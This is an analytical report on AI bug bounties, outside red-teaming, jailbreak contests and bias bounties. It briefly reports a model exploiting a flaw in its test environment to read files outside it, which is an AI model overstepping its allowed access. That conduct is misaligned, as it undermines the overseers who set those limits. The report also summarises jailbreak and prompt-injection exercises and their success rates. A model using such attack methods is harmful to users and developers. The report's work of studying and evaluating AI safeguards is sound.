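Of the 115 people in the rating survey who gave their yearly income from bounties, 90 made less than $30,000, including 33 who made less than about $1,000. Only 12 made $75,000 or more. Most respondents spent 20 hours a week or less hunting for bugs, so some of these low incomes come from part-time work. The survey also missed people who had tried bounties and given up.

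Money ranked first among the benefits, narrowly ahead of learning. The researchers gave each factor a score, and the chance that a hunter prefers one factor to another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would prefer money to learning about 53% of the time. Reputation scored 0.048, so a hunter would prefer money to reputation about 80% of the time. When choosing between programs, hunters cared most about scope, partly because a wider scope leaves more places to find a bug.

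The bug hunters' worst problem was companies that replied slowly or not at all. The second was disappointing replies, usually involving disagreement over whether a bug was valid, how severe it was, or whether somebody had already reported it. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled such a disagreement. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them, and two admitted they might keep a possible bug to themselves rather than argue about scope. Companies that save money by grading reports harshly may therefore never hear about some flaws.

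Some independent evidence supports the complaint about inconsistent grading. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), an analysis of 9,942 disclosed reports from 316 programs, found that nearly identical reports could get different outcomes and that hunters with better reputations did slightly better.

*Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, describes bounties as insecure gig work. It draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which hosted its launch. They argue that companies rely on vulnerable workers to fix security flaws without giving them the access that a company's own security staff have.

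Many hunters value the freedom. Fourteen of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed mentioned flexible hours, and one contrasted bounties with a developer job full of deadlines. But four kept a full-time job for financial stability, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting full time. Unlike employees, bounty hunters earn nothing for a week in which they find nothing.

### Six rewarded reports

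The Effective Altruism Forum post gives one of the few public figures on AI safety payouts. According to the post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. If $250 is the minimum, every report OpenAI paid for in those three months earned exactly that amount.

The post says the program began in July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026. The earlier date might refer to a private phase, though the post doesn't say so. The post gives the Bio Bounty's reward as $25,000, so its author probably wrote it before OpenAI doubled that sum on July 9. The six rewards may therefore cover less than four months of public operation, and they don't include anything OpenAI has paid since.

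The author favors the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people may have known about the program and looked for flaws, or that OpenAI may have counted as little as possible to spend less.

Low participation seems quite likely given the rewards. Someone who can reliably hijack an agent could instead look for security flaws, where OpenAI's maximum reward was already $100,000, and Google's experience suggests that the most productive hunters notice such differences. OpenAI's security bounty attracted hundreds of hunters soon after it opened in 2023, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023), though ordinary software flaws may just be easier to find.

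Strict acceptance rules probably contribute too, although the program's rules, as quoted in the post, are somewhat less strict than the 50% threshold in OpenAI's announcement. They allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't "a one-off fluke". Strict rules could explain why OpenAI paid for so few reports, but not why the recent ones earned the minimum. Either those flaws were minor or OpenAI graded them severely.

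Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, and shouldn't be reassured by the six payouts, without knowing how many people searched, how many reports they sent and why OpenAI rejected the rest. If 500 skilled hunters had sent 1,000 reports and almost none of the attacks worked, that would be decent evidence that the systems are robust. But if 12 people had sent 20 reports, six payouts would be a respectable success rate and almost no evidence about safety.

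### The flood of AI-written reports

Other bounties receive far more reports than they can handle, partly because of hunters' incentives. Suppose an AI tool can write a plausible report for almost nothing, and each report has a 1% chance of earning $500. Each report then earns $5 on average, so it is profitable to send hundreds. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each one, 100 reports earn the hunter $500 on average and take up 50 hours of the company's time.

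*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains that a clear, well-organized report was often a sign of careful analysis, which helped reviewers judge reports quickly. Because of AI tools, reviewers can no longer rely on clarity and organization in this way.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had long found that about 15% of the security reports they received were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5%, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). If each report takes an hour to check, the time needed to find one real vulnerability rose from about seven hours to 20. The project stopped paying bounties in January 2026, but the number of reports didn't fall.

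Larger organizations had similar trouble. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each bug, and in July it split its bounty into a public program and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

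Stricter rules didn't prevent the October pause in Google's open-source software bounty. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, recounts that Google complained in March of a surge in AI-generated reports to the program. Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a bug, and others described real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach. Google demanded stronger proof for some reports and dropped the rewards for certain lower-tier flaws.

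The pause applies to Google's bounty for flaws in open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Google's bounty for its AI products is a separate program and isn't affected. Markovic notes that Google may still accept some reports about its open-source software through its cloud bounty if the flaw affects a cloud product.

Not all AI-assisted reports are bad, and they have been improving. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, used language models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share that visibly involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share they confirmed rose by about five percentage points per quarter. These are public bug reports of all kinds, so they may not represent reports sent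 to bounty programs for money. But the share of curl's reports that were confirmed had also recovered to about 16% by April 2026, and by October its maintainer was describing the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

Reports were more likely to be valid when AI helped reproduce or diagnose the bug, but using AI to write the report made no difference to validity. Banning AI-written text would therefore not help a company filter out invalid reports. Maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5% of the others, so a company that required a working demonstration would still need staff to check it.

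### Remedies and the people they exclude

Oyama and colleagues describe several ways platforms and companies have tried to reduce the number of low-quality reports. Immunefi, which specializes in cryptocurrency software, limits new hunters to one report a day until they earn their first payment. Cantina requires a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam and refunds if the hunter was honestly mistaken. Bugcrowd permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. The HackerOne program for the software project Node.js blocks newcomers with no record of valid reports.

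Deposits are the most direct way to make spam unprofitable. If a report has a 1% chance of earning $500 and a 99% chance of losing a $20 deposit, the sender loses about $15 on average. A careful hunter who makes an honest mistake gets the deposit back, provided the reviewer recognizes it as one. But deposits are harder to pay for people without ordinary bank accounts, and identity checks shut out hunters in some countries entirely.

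Demanding proof of an attack can exclude valid reports too. The security firm GitGuardian said that it found leaked private keys, which work like passwords, but that its reports were closed without payment. The reviewers wanted proof that the keys could do damage, and getting it would have meant attacking somebody's system.

Oyama and colleagues also used a mathematical model to study when such rules hurt the company they are meant to protect. In the model, skilled hunters and criminals race to find the same severe bugs. Stricter rules make taking part less worthwhile for hunters, so some leave, while criminals are unaffected because they never submit reports. The company saves money on reviewing reports but suffers more break-ins.

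In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of skilled hunters from about 26 to nine. The company's total costs rise by 9% if reviewing reports is free, barely change if the reviewing cost is moderate, and fall if it is above a threshold. That threshold is higher for companies that would lose more from a break-in, so stricter rules are less likely to save them money.

However, the model leaves out people who send junk reports, and deterring them is an important benefit of these rules. It assumes that the number of reports depends on how hard skilled hunters search, so all the savings come from losing those hunters' reports. A rule that mostly stopped spammers could work much better than the model suggests, though the warning still seems to point in the right direction for rules that burden everyone.

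Curl's experience shows how hard the choice is. Months before ending the bounty, its maintainer acknowledged that even reducing the reward would deter some highly skilled researchers. Ending it gave those researchers less reason to look for bugs and did not reduce the number of reports.

Rules based on a hunter's record avoid some of this damage, because established experts can keep submitting. They instead restrict newcomers and the incidental hunters whom Wang and colleagues describe. A person who finds one serious flaw while using a product has no record of valid reports, so under the Node.js rule they can't report it or start building a record.

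## What does red-teaming by outsiders find?

Outside red-teamers find dangerous abilities in AI systems, ways around their safeguards, and sometimes behavior that nobody had thought to test for. Some are experts whom a developer commissions before release, some compete for prizes, and others try a model for an hour at a public event. Their findings can show that a flaw exists, but not how often ordinary users run into it. Developers tend to disclose little about what they changed in response.

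*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military, which by the 1960s used it for the side that played the Soviet Union in exercises.

| Form | Who picks the testers | What they test | Time allowed | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned experts | The developer | Usually an unreleased model, with or without its safeguards | Hours to months | What the developer chooses to report, and sometimes the testers' own account |
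| Prize contest | Anyone may enter public rounds, but the organizer vets entrants to private ones | In public rounds, models with safeguards on, in simulated settings | About two weeks for one 2026 contest | Selected results |
| Public event | Mostly whoever turns up | Models that developers agree to lend or have already released | 50 minutes each at one event, two days at another | Totals soon afterward, and sometimes a fuller report later |

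### How OpenAI commissions experts

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company does it.

Staff first list what they don't know about a new model, who might misuse it, and whom that could hurt. For example, they might ask whether a model used for hiring treats people differently by race or religion. These questions guide their choice of testers, who may include individual specialists, academic groups and red-teaming firms. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's potential to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and biased depictions of people.

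OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early test results. The experts can then add to the list, but a danger that neither group thinks of may go untested.

OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers get. Testing an early version without safeguards helps developers decide what protections the model needs, but that version is harder to use and differs from what customers will get. With a later version, testers can attack the safeguards, but even a nearly finished version may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the released product. Testers can examine all the protections together only after release, when the public is already using the model.

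Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known threat may get specific areas to test and a set format for their findings. The interface also affects what they find. Access through code lets testers run many prompts automatically, while using the ordinary product shows them what a customer would experience. For each finding, testers typically record the conversation, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating.

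OpenAI's staff then decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave. They can also turn findings into tests that are easily repeated on later models. For DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers', then used an automated grader to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused forbidden requests or rewrote them acceptably.

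One of the most useful findings came from people testing GPT-4o's speech feature, who noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without any attack. OpenAI added protections and built a test that detects when the model uses a voice other than the approved ones. A company is unlikely to have a test for this before somebody has heard it happen, which is a good reason to let testers explore.

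Ahmad and colleagues also list drawbacks. The work is expensive, and its results can go out of date when the company updates the model. Testers may suffer psychological harm from working with hateful or violent material. Their early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models become more expert, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

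### What commissioned testers reported in 2026

A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes tests by three outside organizations. The nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's abilities in biology, the security lab Irregular tested its hacking abilities, and the startup Gray Swan tested its resistance to prompt injection.

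SecureBio and Irregular mostly measured what the model could do, rather than looking for mistakes. SecureBio received several versions of the model, including one that OpenAI had prepared not to refuse requests. SecureBio asked that version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and the rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On another test, one answer earned full marks for the first time, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether it would work in practice. Ahmad and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that even specialists can struggle to judge how dangerous an expert-level answer is.

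Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successful attacks used previously unknown vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It never broke into a fully hardened target. Irregular published these totals itself in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so readers don't have to rely only on OpenAI's summary. But Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so its account isn't fully independent.

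Sometimes the model misbehaves during the test. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in the test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Governments also employ expert testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That result can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, so the institute also compares how much effort an attack takes. For some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

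The institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that the testers needed about six hours. Reporting the time is more useful than reporting only that the safeguards failed, because other testers can try to beat that time on the next model.

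### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan also runs Arena, an online platform where people compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules. It opened in September 2024, when most of the targets were chatbots. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants broke some open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Breaking models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually do it within about a day.

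Gray Swan relaunched Arena on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2. Contestants work in simulated environments, so a hijacked agent shouldn't damage anything real.

Gray Swan's public contests use models with their safeguards on. It also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants in the private contests must pass vetting and sign nondisclosure agreements. A company can therefore have many outsiders test its most sensitive models without the public learning what they found.

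The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's cofounder and chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. Attacking an agent requires setting up a realistic test environment, which takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

Fredrikson runs a business that sells this kind of testing, and saying that testers are scarce helps to advertise the new Arena, which offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid work. But a shortage is also awkward for the head of a crowd-testing company to admit. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI likewise expected in 2024 that more robust models would take more effort to jailbreak.

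Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, measured by participation in its Discord chat channel. Fredrikson said the number hasn't fallen, though only because Gray Swan has worked to keep people engaged. But people can stay in the channel long after the contests have become too hard for them, so its size doesn't show whether the number of capable testers is shrinking. If it is, a fall in successful attacks could mean that the models are stronger, that fewer good attackers are trying, or both.

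Contests can also supply attacks for later tests. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks selected from Arena contests held earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's automated prompt injections failed 99.79% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.03), well below 8.5%. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the crowd contributed attacks that were harder to resist than OpenAI's own.

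### Two public events at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models were tested, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized the event with AI Village, the conference's AI community. The testers included 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states.

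According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, several companies were interested in taking part until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People then began posting its failures online, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff worried that the event would lead to more such posts. By the end of January, the organizers had decided to cancel, but a successful trial with students and support from the White House revived the plan. The companies agreed to take part if the organizers hid which model was which and held back the findings for six months.

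Each participant had 50 minutes with a model chosen at random, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. They could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or invent a US law. Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded.

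The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. The slides list the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%.

Participants had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number but only 191 on the least popular task, which was to show that the model answered similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently. They had 50 minutes to win points, so it made sense to choose the quicker task. A hidden number is easy to recognize, while showing an inconsistency takes at least two answers and some judgment.

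In one task, participants tried to get harmful behavior in another language that the model wouldn't show in English. The task produced 414 conversations, or 2.4% of the total, spread across eight developers' models and every language the participants knew. That is far too few to show how safe any one model is in a particular language, such as Tagalog.

Grading such work is difficult too. At a trial at Howard University that July, the organizer who wrote the recap lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions. The organizers concluded that one person could do the initial sorting but that final grades needed several people. Even with about one grader for every five participants, they barely kept up.

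The recap also advises future organizers to limit the number of messages in easier tasks. A participant who can send 12 messages in one conversation may keep pushing until the model complies. If each conversation allows only one message, the same person has to try 12 different ideas, which reveals more about where the model fails.

The organizer thought the biggest risk was a model doing something harmful in response to an innocent request. At the previous year's conference, someone had typed "good nurses" into an image generator and got sexual images. While preparing for the 2023 event, the organizers also saw an open model write a detailed kidnapping story in response to a message about the ages of someone's children. But most of the 21 tasks told people to make the model misbehave, so the contest was poorly suited to measuring this risk.

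The organizers published a fuller report in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes its subjects as information integrity, privacy and societal harm.

The 2024 event, which paid bounties for flaws in OLMo, drew less than a quarter as many people. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that the event shifted from one-off prompts that got bad responses from several models to practice in reporting flaws in a single model. Participants used a shared open-source testing tool called Inspect and had to find flaws that the model card didn't mention. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the grand prize winner, compares a model card, which describes what the model is supposed to do, to a nutrition label.

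These rules, which resemble Cattell and colleagues' proposed definition of a flaw, made reports more useful to developers but harder to write. In 2023 a student could complete a task in a few minutes, while most 2024 submissions failed the first review.

### Why a success count isn't a failure rate

Graders accepted 42% of the conversations submitted in 2023. Participants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so this figure mainly measures how often graders agreed with them, not how often chatbots fail. Of all conversations, 15.5% led to an accepted submission. The three prize winners got 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, which reflects their skill as well as the models' weaknesses.

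These figures come from people trying to get bad answers, which ordinary users mostly aren't doing, so they don't measure how often ordinary users get one. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day. If ten are attacks like those at DEF CON and 42% of them succeed, about four attacks get through each day. If 0.1% of the remaining conversations also go wrong, that adds about 1,000 failures. Halving the success rate of attacks would prevent only about two failures a day, though those two might be much worse than the rest.

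A low contest score can mislead in the other direction, because a model that is nearly impossible to trick could still give worried parents bad medical advice. OpenAI built many of its own tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it similarly warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

The results also depend on the number of attempts. If every scenario in Gray Swan's test were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. The 15-attempt figure is more relevant to a company facing a persistent attacker, but neither figure measures how often an agent meets a planted instruction.

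Contest results are better for comparing models. Both OpenAI models faced the same selected attacks, so the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is decent evidence of progress against attacks of that kind. The 8.5% figure may still overstate the newer model's safety, because the attacks were recorded, and human contestants would adapt theirs to the new target.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and regulators treat it as an answer to every risk. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six red-teaming exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, two of Anthropic's and the 2023 DEF CON event.

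They found the goals were often vague. Some exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more just looked for "harmful" behavior. Organizers hoped broad instructions would lead testers to explore widely, but some testers with little time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. If a company never defines success, it can also report almost any outcome as a success.

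Most of the papers, 69 of 104, dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues think the disputed harms get too much attention. But they count requests for bomb-making instructions among them, which many people would consider a serious danger, so the imbalance may be less worrying than it appears.

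The choice of testers also affects what an exercise finds. Crowds at events or on gig-work sites got about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. Handpicked experts can go deeper, but whoever picks them may introduce bias. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) adds that red-teaming often happens before release and draws on groups chosen in advance rather than everyone the system affects.

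The most serious complaint is that nobody has to act on the findings. All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of what went wrong, and Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Outside testers can recommend stopping a release, which a company's own testers may be reluctant to do, but they usually can't force the company to stop it.

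Defenders can reply that red-teaming works even if companies oversell it. Feffer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff accept that skepticism about current efforts is healthy, and explain that red-teaming is meant to go beyond standard model tests by imitating real attacks on the whole product. Some findings also lead to fixes. Before releasing DALL-E 2, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because outside testers had found a way to get sexual images past them.

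Testers don't always need to represent the public. A virologist is a better judge of dangerous virology than a random sample of users. Representation matters more when testing for bias or bad advice, because the people affected may notice things that no specialist would.

Public reporting has also improved since 2024. The GPT-6 Astra system card names its outside testers and gives their scores, including unflattering ones. But OpenAI still chose which results to include, and many of the outside results concern the model's abilities, which are easier to score than harm to people in daily use.

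The criticism seems right when companies offer red-teaming as a general assurance of safety. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic said it had done extensive internal and external red-teaming to ensure that its model Claude Fable 5 couldn't easily be jailbroken. Soon after the launch, Anthropic was disputing an alleged jailbreak. Outsiders can't judge such an assurance without knowing how much testing was done and what would have counted as a failure, and the same problem applies to OpenAI's six bounty payouts.

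Ahmad and colleagues concede that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers discover. For example, a regulator could rule before testing begins that a developer may not release a model if experts find a universal jailbreak within 20 hours. If they did, the developer would have to fix the model or delay its release, and couldn't decide afterward that the result was acceptable.

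## Can bounties find bias and other social harms?

Bounties can find bias, where a system treats some groups of people worse than others. When Twitter offered prizes in 2021 for evidence of bias in its photo-cropping software, entrants found kinds within a week that the company's own study hadn't covered. Later bias bounties have been short contests with small prizes, often on datasets rather than working products. Researchers have designed a bounty that checks reports and repairs the model automatically, but it needs data with known right answers, which doesn't exist for many harms from chatbots.

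### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter cropped photos with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. In 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the software favored his face over a Black colleague's. Other users began testing it on photos of people of different races, genders and ages, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter analyzed the model and confirmed that it treated people unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones.

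That summer Twitter (2021) released the model and the cropping code, and asked outsiders to find harms its staff had missed. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter the contest between July 30 and August 6. It was separate from Twitter's security bounty, whose staff would close any bias report as "Not Applicable".

Entrants had to supply code that reproduced the harm, a written case for why it mattered, and a suggested score. Four judges then graded the entries. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes a rubric that gave points for the type of harm and multiplied them by several other factors.

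| Criterion | What raised the score |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Denigration, stereotyping or underrepresentation, rather than reputational, psychological or economic harm |
| Cause | Ordinary photos, rather than images someone had doctored |
| Damage | Severe harm, or harm across several aspects of identity |
| Reach | More affected users |
| Likelihood (ordinary photos only) | Harm that is more likely to occur |
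| Ease of attack (doctored images only) | Less skill and effort needed |
| Quality of the entry | A strong justification, conclusive evidence and creativity |

Security bounties mostly pay for what an attacker could do, but Twitter's bias bounty gave more points to harm that happened without an attacker. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the rubric as the hardest part of the project, because it had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of.

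Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize by altering faces until the model was less likely to crop them out. The altered faces tended to be slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The company HALT AI won $1,000 for showing that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos. An entry showing that the model favored English over Arabic script in memes won the $500 third prize.

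Twitter also gave two special prizes of $1,000. One winner showed that the model preferred emojis with lighter skin, and the other showed that a simple border around an image could prevent cropping.

Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that more than 30 individuals and teams entered, including a high school student. One entrant found that the model jumped to the last panel of comic strips, which spoiled the ending. A company might not think to test for this kind of failure, which treats no group unfairly. Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year".

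That is good evidence that outsiders can widen a search quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether a bounty gets bias fixed, because Twitter was already phasing out the model. The organizers planned to use their rubric in the company's internal risk assessments and hoped other companies would adopt it. But Twitter never published the winning entries' scores, so outsiders couldn't see how the judges had applied the rubric. Kucenko and colleagues found no further public bias bounty from Twitter, now X.

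### What carries over from security

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, a report by Kenway, François and colleagues. They interviewed people who ran security bounties, including HackerOne executives, and used Twitter's contest as a case study. A few companies had already extended bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook paid for reports of data abuse, and Rockstar Games paid for reports of systematic errors in software that flagged cheating players.

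Kenway and colleagues thought the community around security bounties was worth copying. Bounty platforms offer training materials and tools, and their members write more for each other. People looking for bias need something similar, but Kenway and colleagues warn against a community that admits only computer scientists. They want organizers to recruit and keep community advocates too, and to pay everyone fairly.

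The rest of the process is harder to borrow. Kenway and colleagues argue that companies will collect findings they can't act on unless they have "digestive systems" for reports of social harm, like those that mature security teams have for software flaws.

Disclosure is the other difficulty, because bounty platforms earn their money from the companies whose systems hunters test, and those companies can usually keep hunters' findings secret. According to AIhub's summary, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), the report therefore calls for more protection for researchers who study a system without its owner's cooperation, and for guaranteed public disclosure in some form.

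The case for secrecy seems weaker for bias and other social harms than for biological jailbreaks. Telling the public that a cropping tool overlooks people with white hair gives attackers little to use, and it lets those people choose another tool. Twitter let entrants publish their findings after a set period without asking permission, which is far more open than the nondisclosure agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

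Kenway and colleagues were more critical of other parts of the contest. Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the users who had found the original problem for free. It also took little risk, because users had already exposed the model's flaws and the company had published its own study.

Their most important objection is to the points for reach. If a harm scores higher when it affects more users, entrants have less reason to look for harm to a small group, such as trans people. But dropping the reach criterion would make it harder for a company with limited staff to decide which harms to fix first. A separate prize for harm to small groups might avoid both problems.

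At a workshop described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, queer researchers raised the related concern that the public rarely has a say in what counts as a winning entry, and that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest. Participants also noted that taking part could expose people to hateful material or reveal their sexuality. The organizers concluded that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them. Twitter's company-run contest did find bias against older people and Arabic speakers, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. The claim is more convincing when applied to what happens after bias is found, because Twitter alone decided what to do with the findings.

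### Why few companies pay for bias reports

Kayser-Bril, who wrote for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, praised Twitter's openness but doubted that other companies would follow. The prize pool equaled about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and roughly 25 entrants got nothing. He compared the average prize of $1,400 with an average of more than $10,000 for a security bug.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Google's main bounty paid about $1,500 per bug before its 2024 increase, close to Twitter's average prize. The bigger difference is that Google paid for each distinct valid bug, while Twitter paid only five winners, no matter how many entrants submitted valid, original findings.

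Kayser-Bril's argument about incentives is stronger. Customers care about security, and the law may require companies to disclose data breaches. But the people harmed by a biased algorithm often aren't the ones paying for it, and the agencies that enforce discrimination law lack the money and skill to examine algorithms. France's expert group for examining them had about 20 people. He concluded that companies would offer decent rewards, and open more important algorithms to scrutiny, only if regulators pressed them to.

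Communications of the ACM reports that industry observers consider bias bounties a cost-effective way to get many people to examine an algorithm. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at Forrester Research, adds that companies have blind spots because they often don't talk to the people their algorithms affect. But Twitter's contest was so cheap partly because most entrants worked for free, which is what Kayser-Bril objected to.

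Events have mostly supported him. The British government and the US standards agency NIST both recommended bias bounties, and Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer them or something similar in 2022. But when Kucenko and colleagues ended their search in November 2024, Twitter was still the only company they had found that had run one on its own AI tool. They could find only public programs, so they may have missed private ones.

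Companies may also hesitate to announce a bias bounty because it can look like an admission of bias, and press coverage may focus on the failures rather than on the company's willingness to look for them. Fixing a confirmed problem can also be expensive, because the company may have to start again with new data or withdraw the model.

### A bounty that repairs the model

Companies also have trouble telling a good bias report from a bad one. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report that a model is biased may itself be biased, and that outsiders may be unable to tell. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) offers a solution for models that make predictions, such as whether someone has a job.

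A participant submits a rule, *g*, that identifies a group of people, and a model, *h*, that predicts better for that group than the current model does. The organizer tests both on cases with known answers that participants haven't seen (held-out data). Someone who has only collected the current model's mistakes will fail this test, because *h* must also do better on new cases.

By supplying *h*, participants prove that an improvement is possible. A face-recognition system may do badly on blurry photos, for example, but it isn't at fault if no model can do better. Requiring this of participants may still seem unfair, since fixing a model is normally the company's job.

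Let μ be the group's share of all cases, and let Δ be the amount by which *h* reduces the error rate within the group. The organizer accepts the submission if μ × Δ is at least ε, a threshold set in advance.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of cases. The current model gets 30% of them wrong, and *h* gets 20% wrong. Then μ × Δ = 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01. The organizer updates the system to use *h* for the group and keeps the old model for everyone else, so total error falls by one percentage point, say from 15% to 14%.

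This also limits how many submissions the organizer can accept, because each accepted submission lowers total error by at least ε and error can't fall below zero. If a model starts with 15% error and ε is one percentage point, the organizer can accept at most 15 submissions. An organizer who pays $1,000 for each percentage point of error removed would never pay more than $15,000, however many people took part.

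Groups often overlap, so a fix for young people might make predictions worse for Black women, whom an earlier fix had helped. In that case the algorithm adds a repair, which makes predictions for Black women using whichever earlier version of the model worked best for them. Repairs also count toward the limit.

In practice the organizer can only estimate μ × Δ from a sample. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore accept a submission if the measured improvement is at least three-quarters of ε. With enough data, it is very likely that each accepted submission truly reduces error by at least half of ε. The limit on accepted submissions then becomes 2/ε, or 200 when ε is one percentage point.

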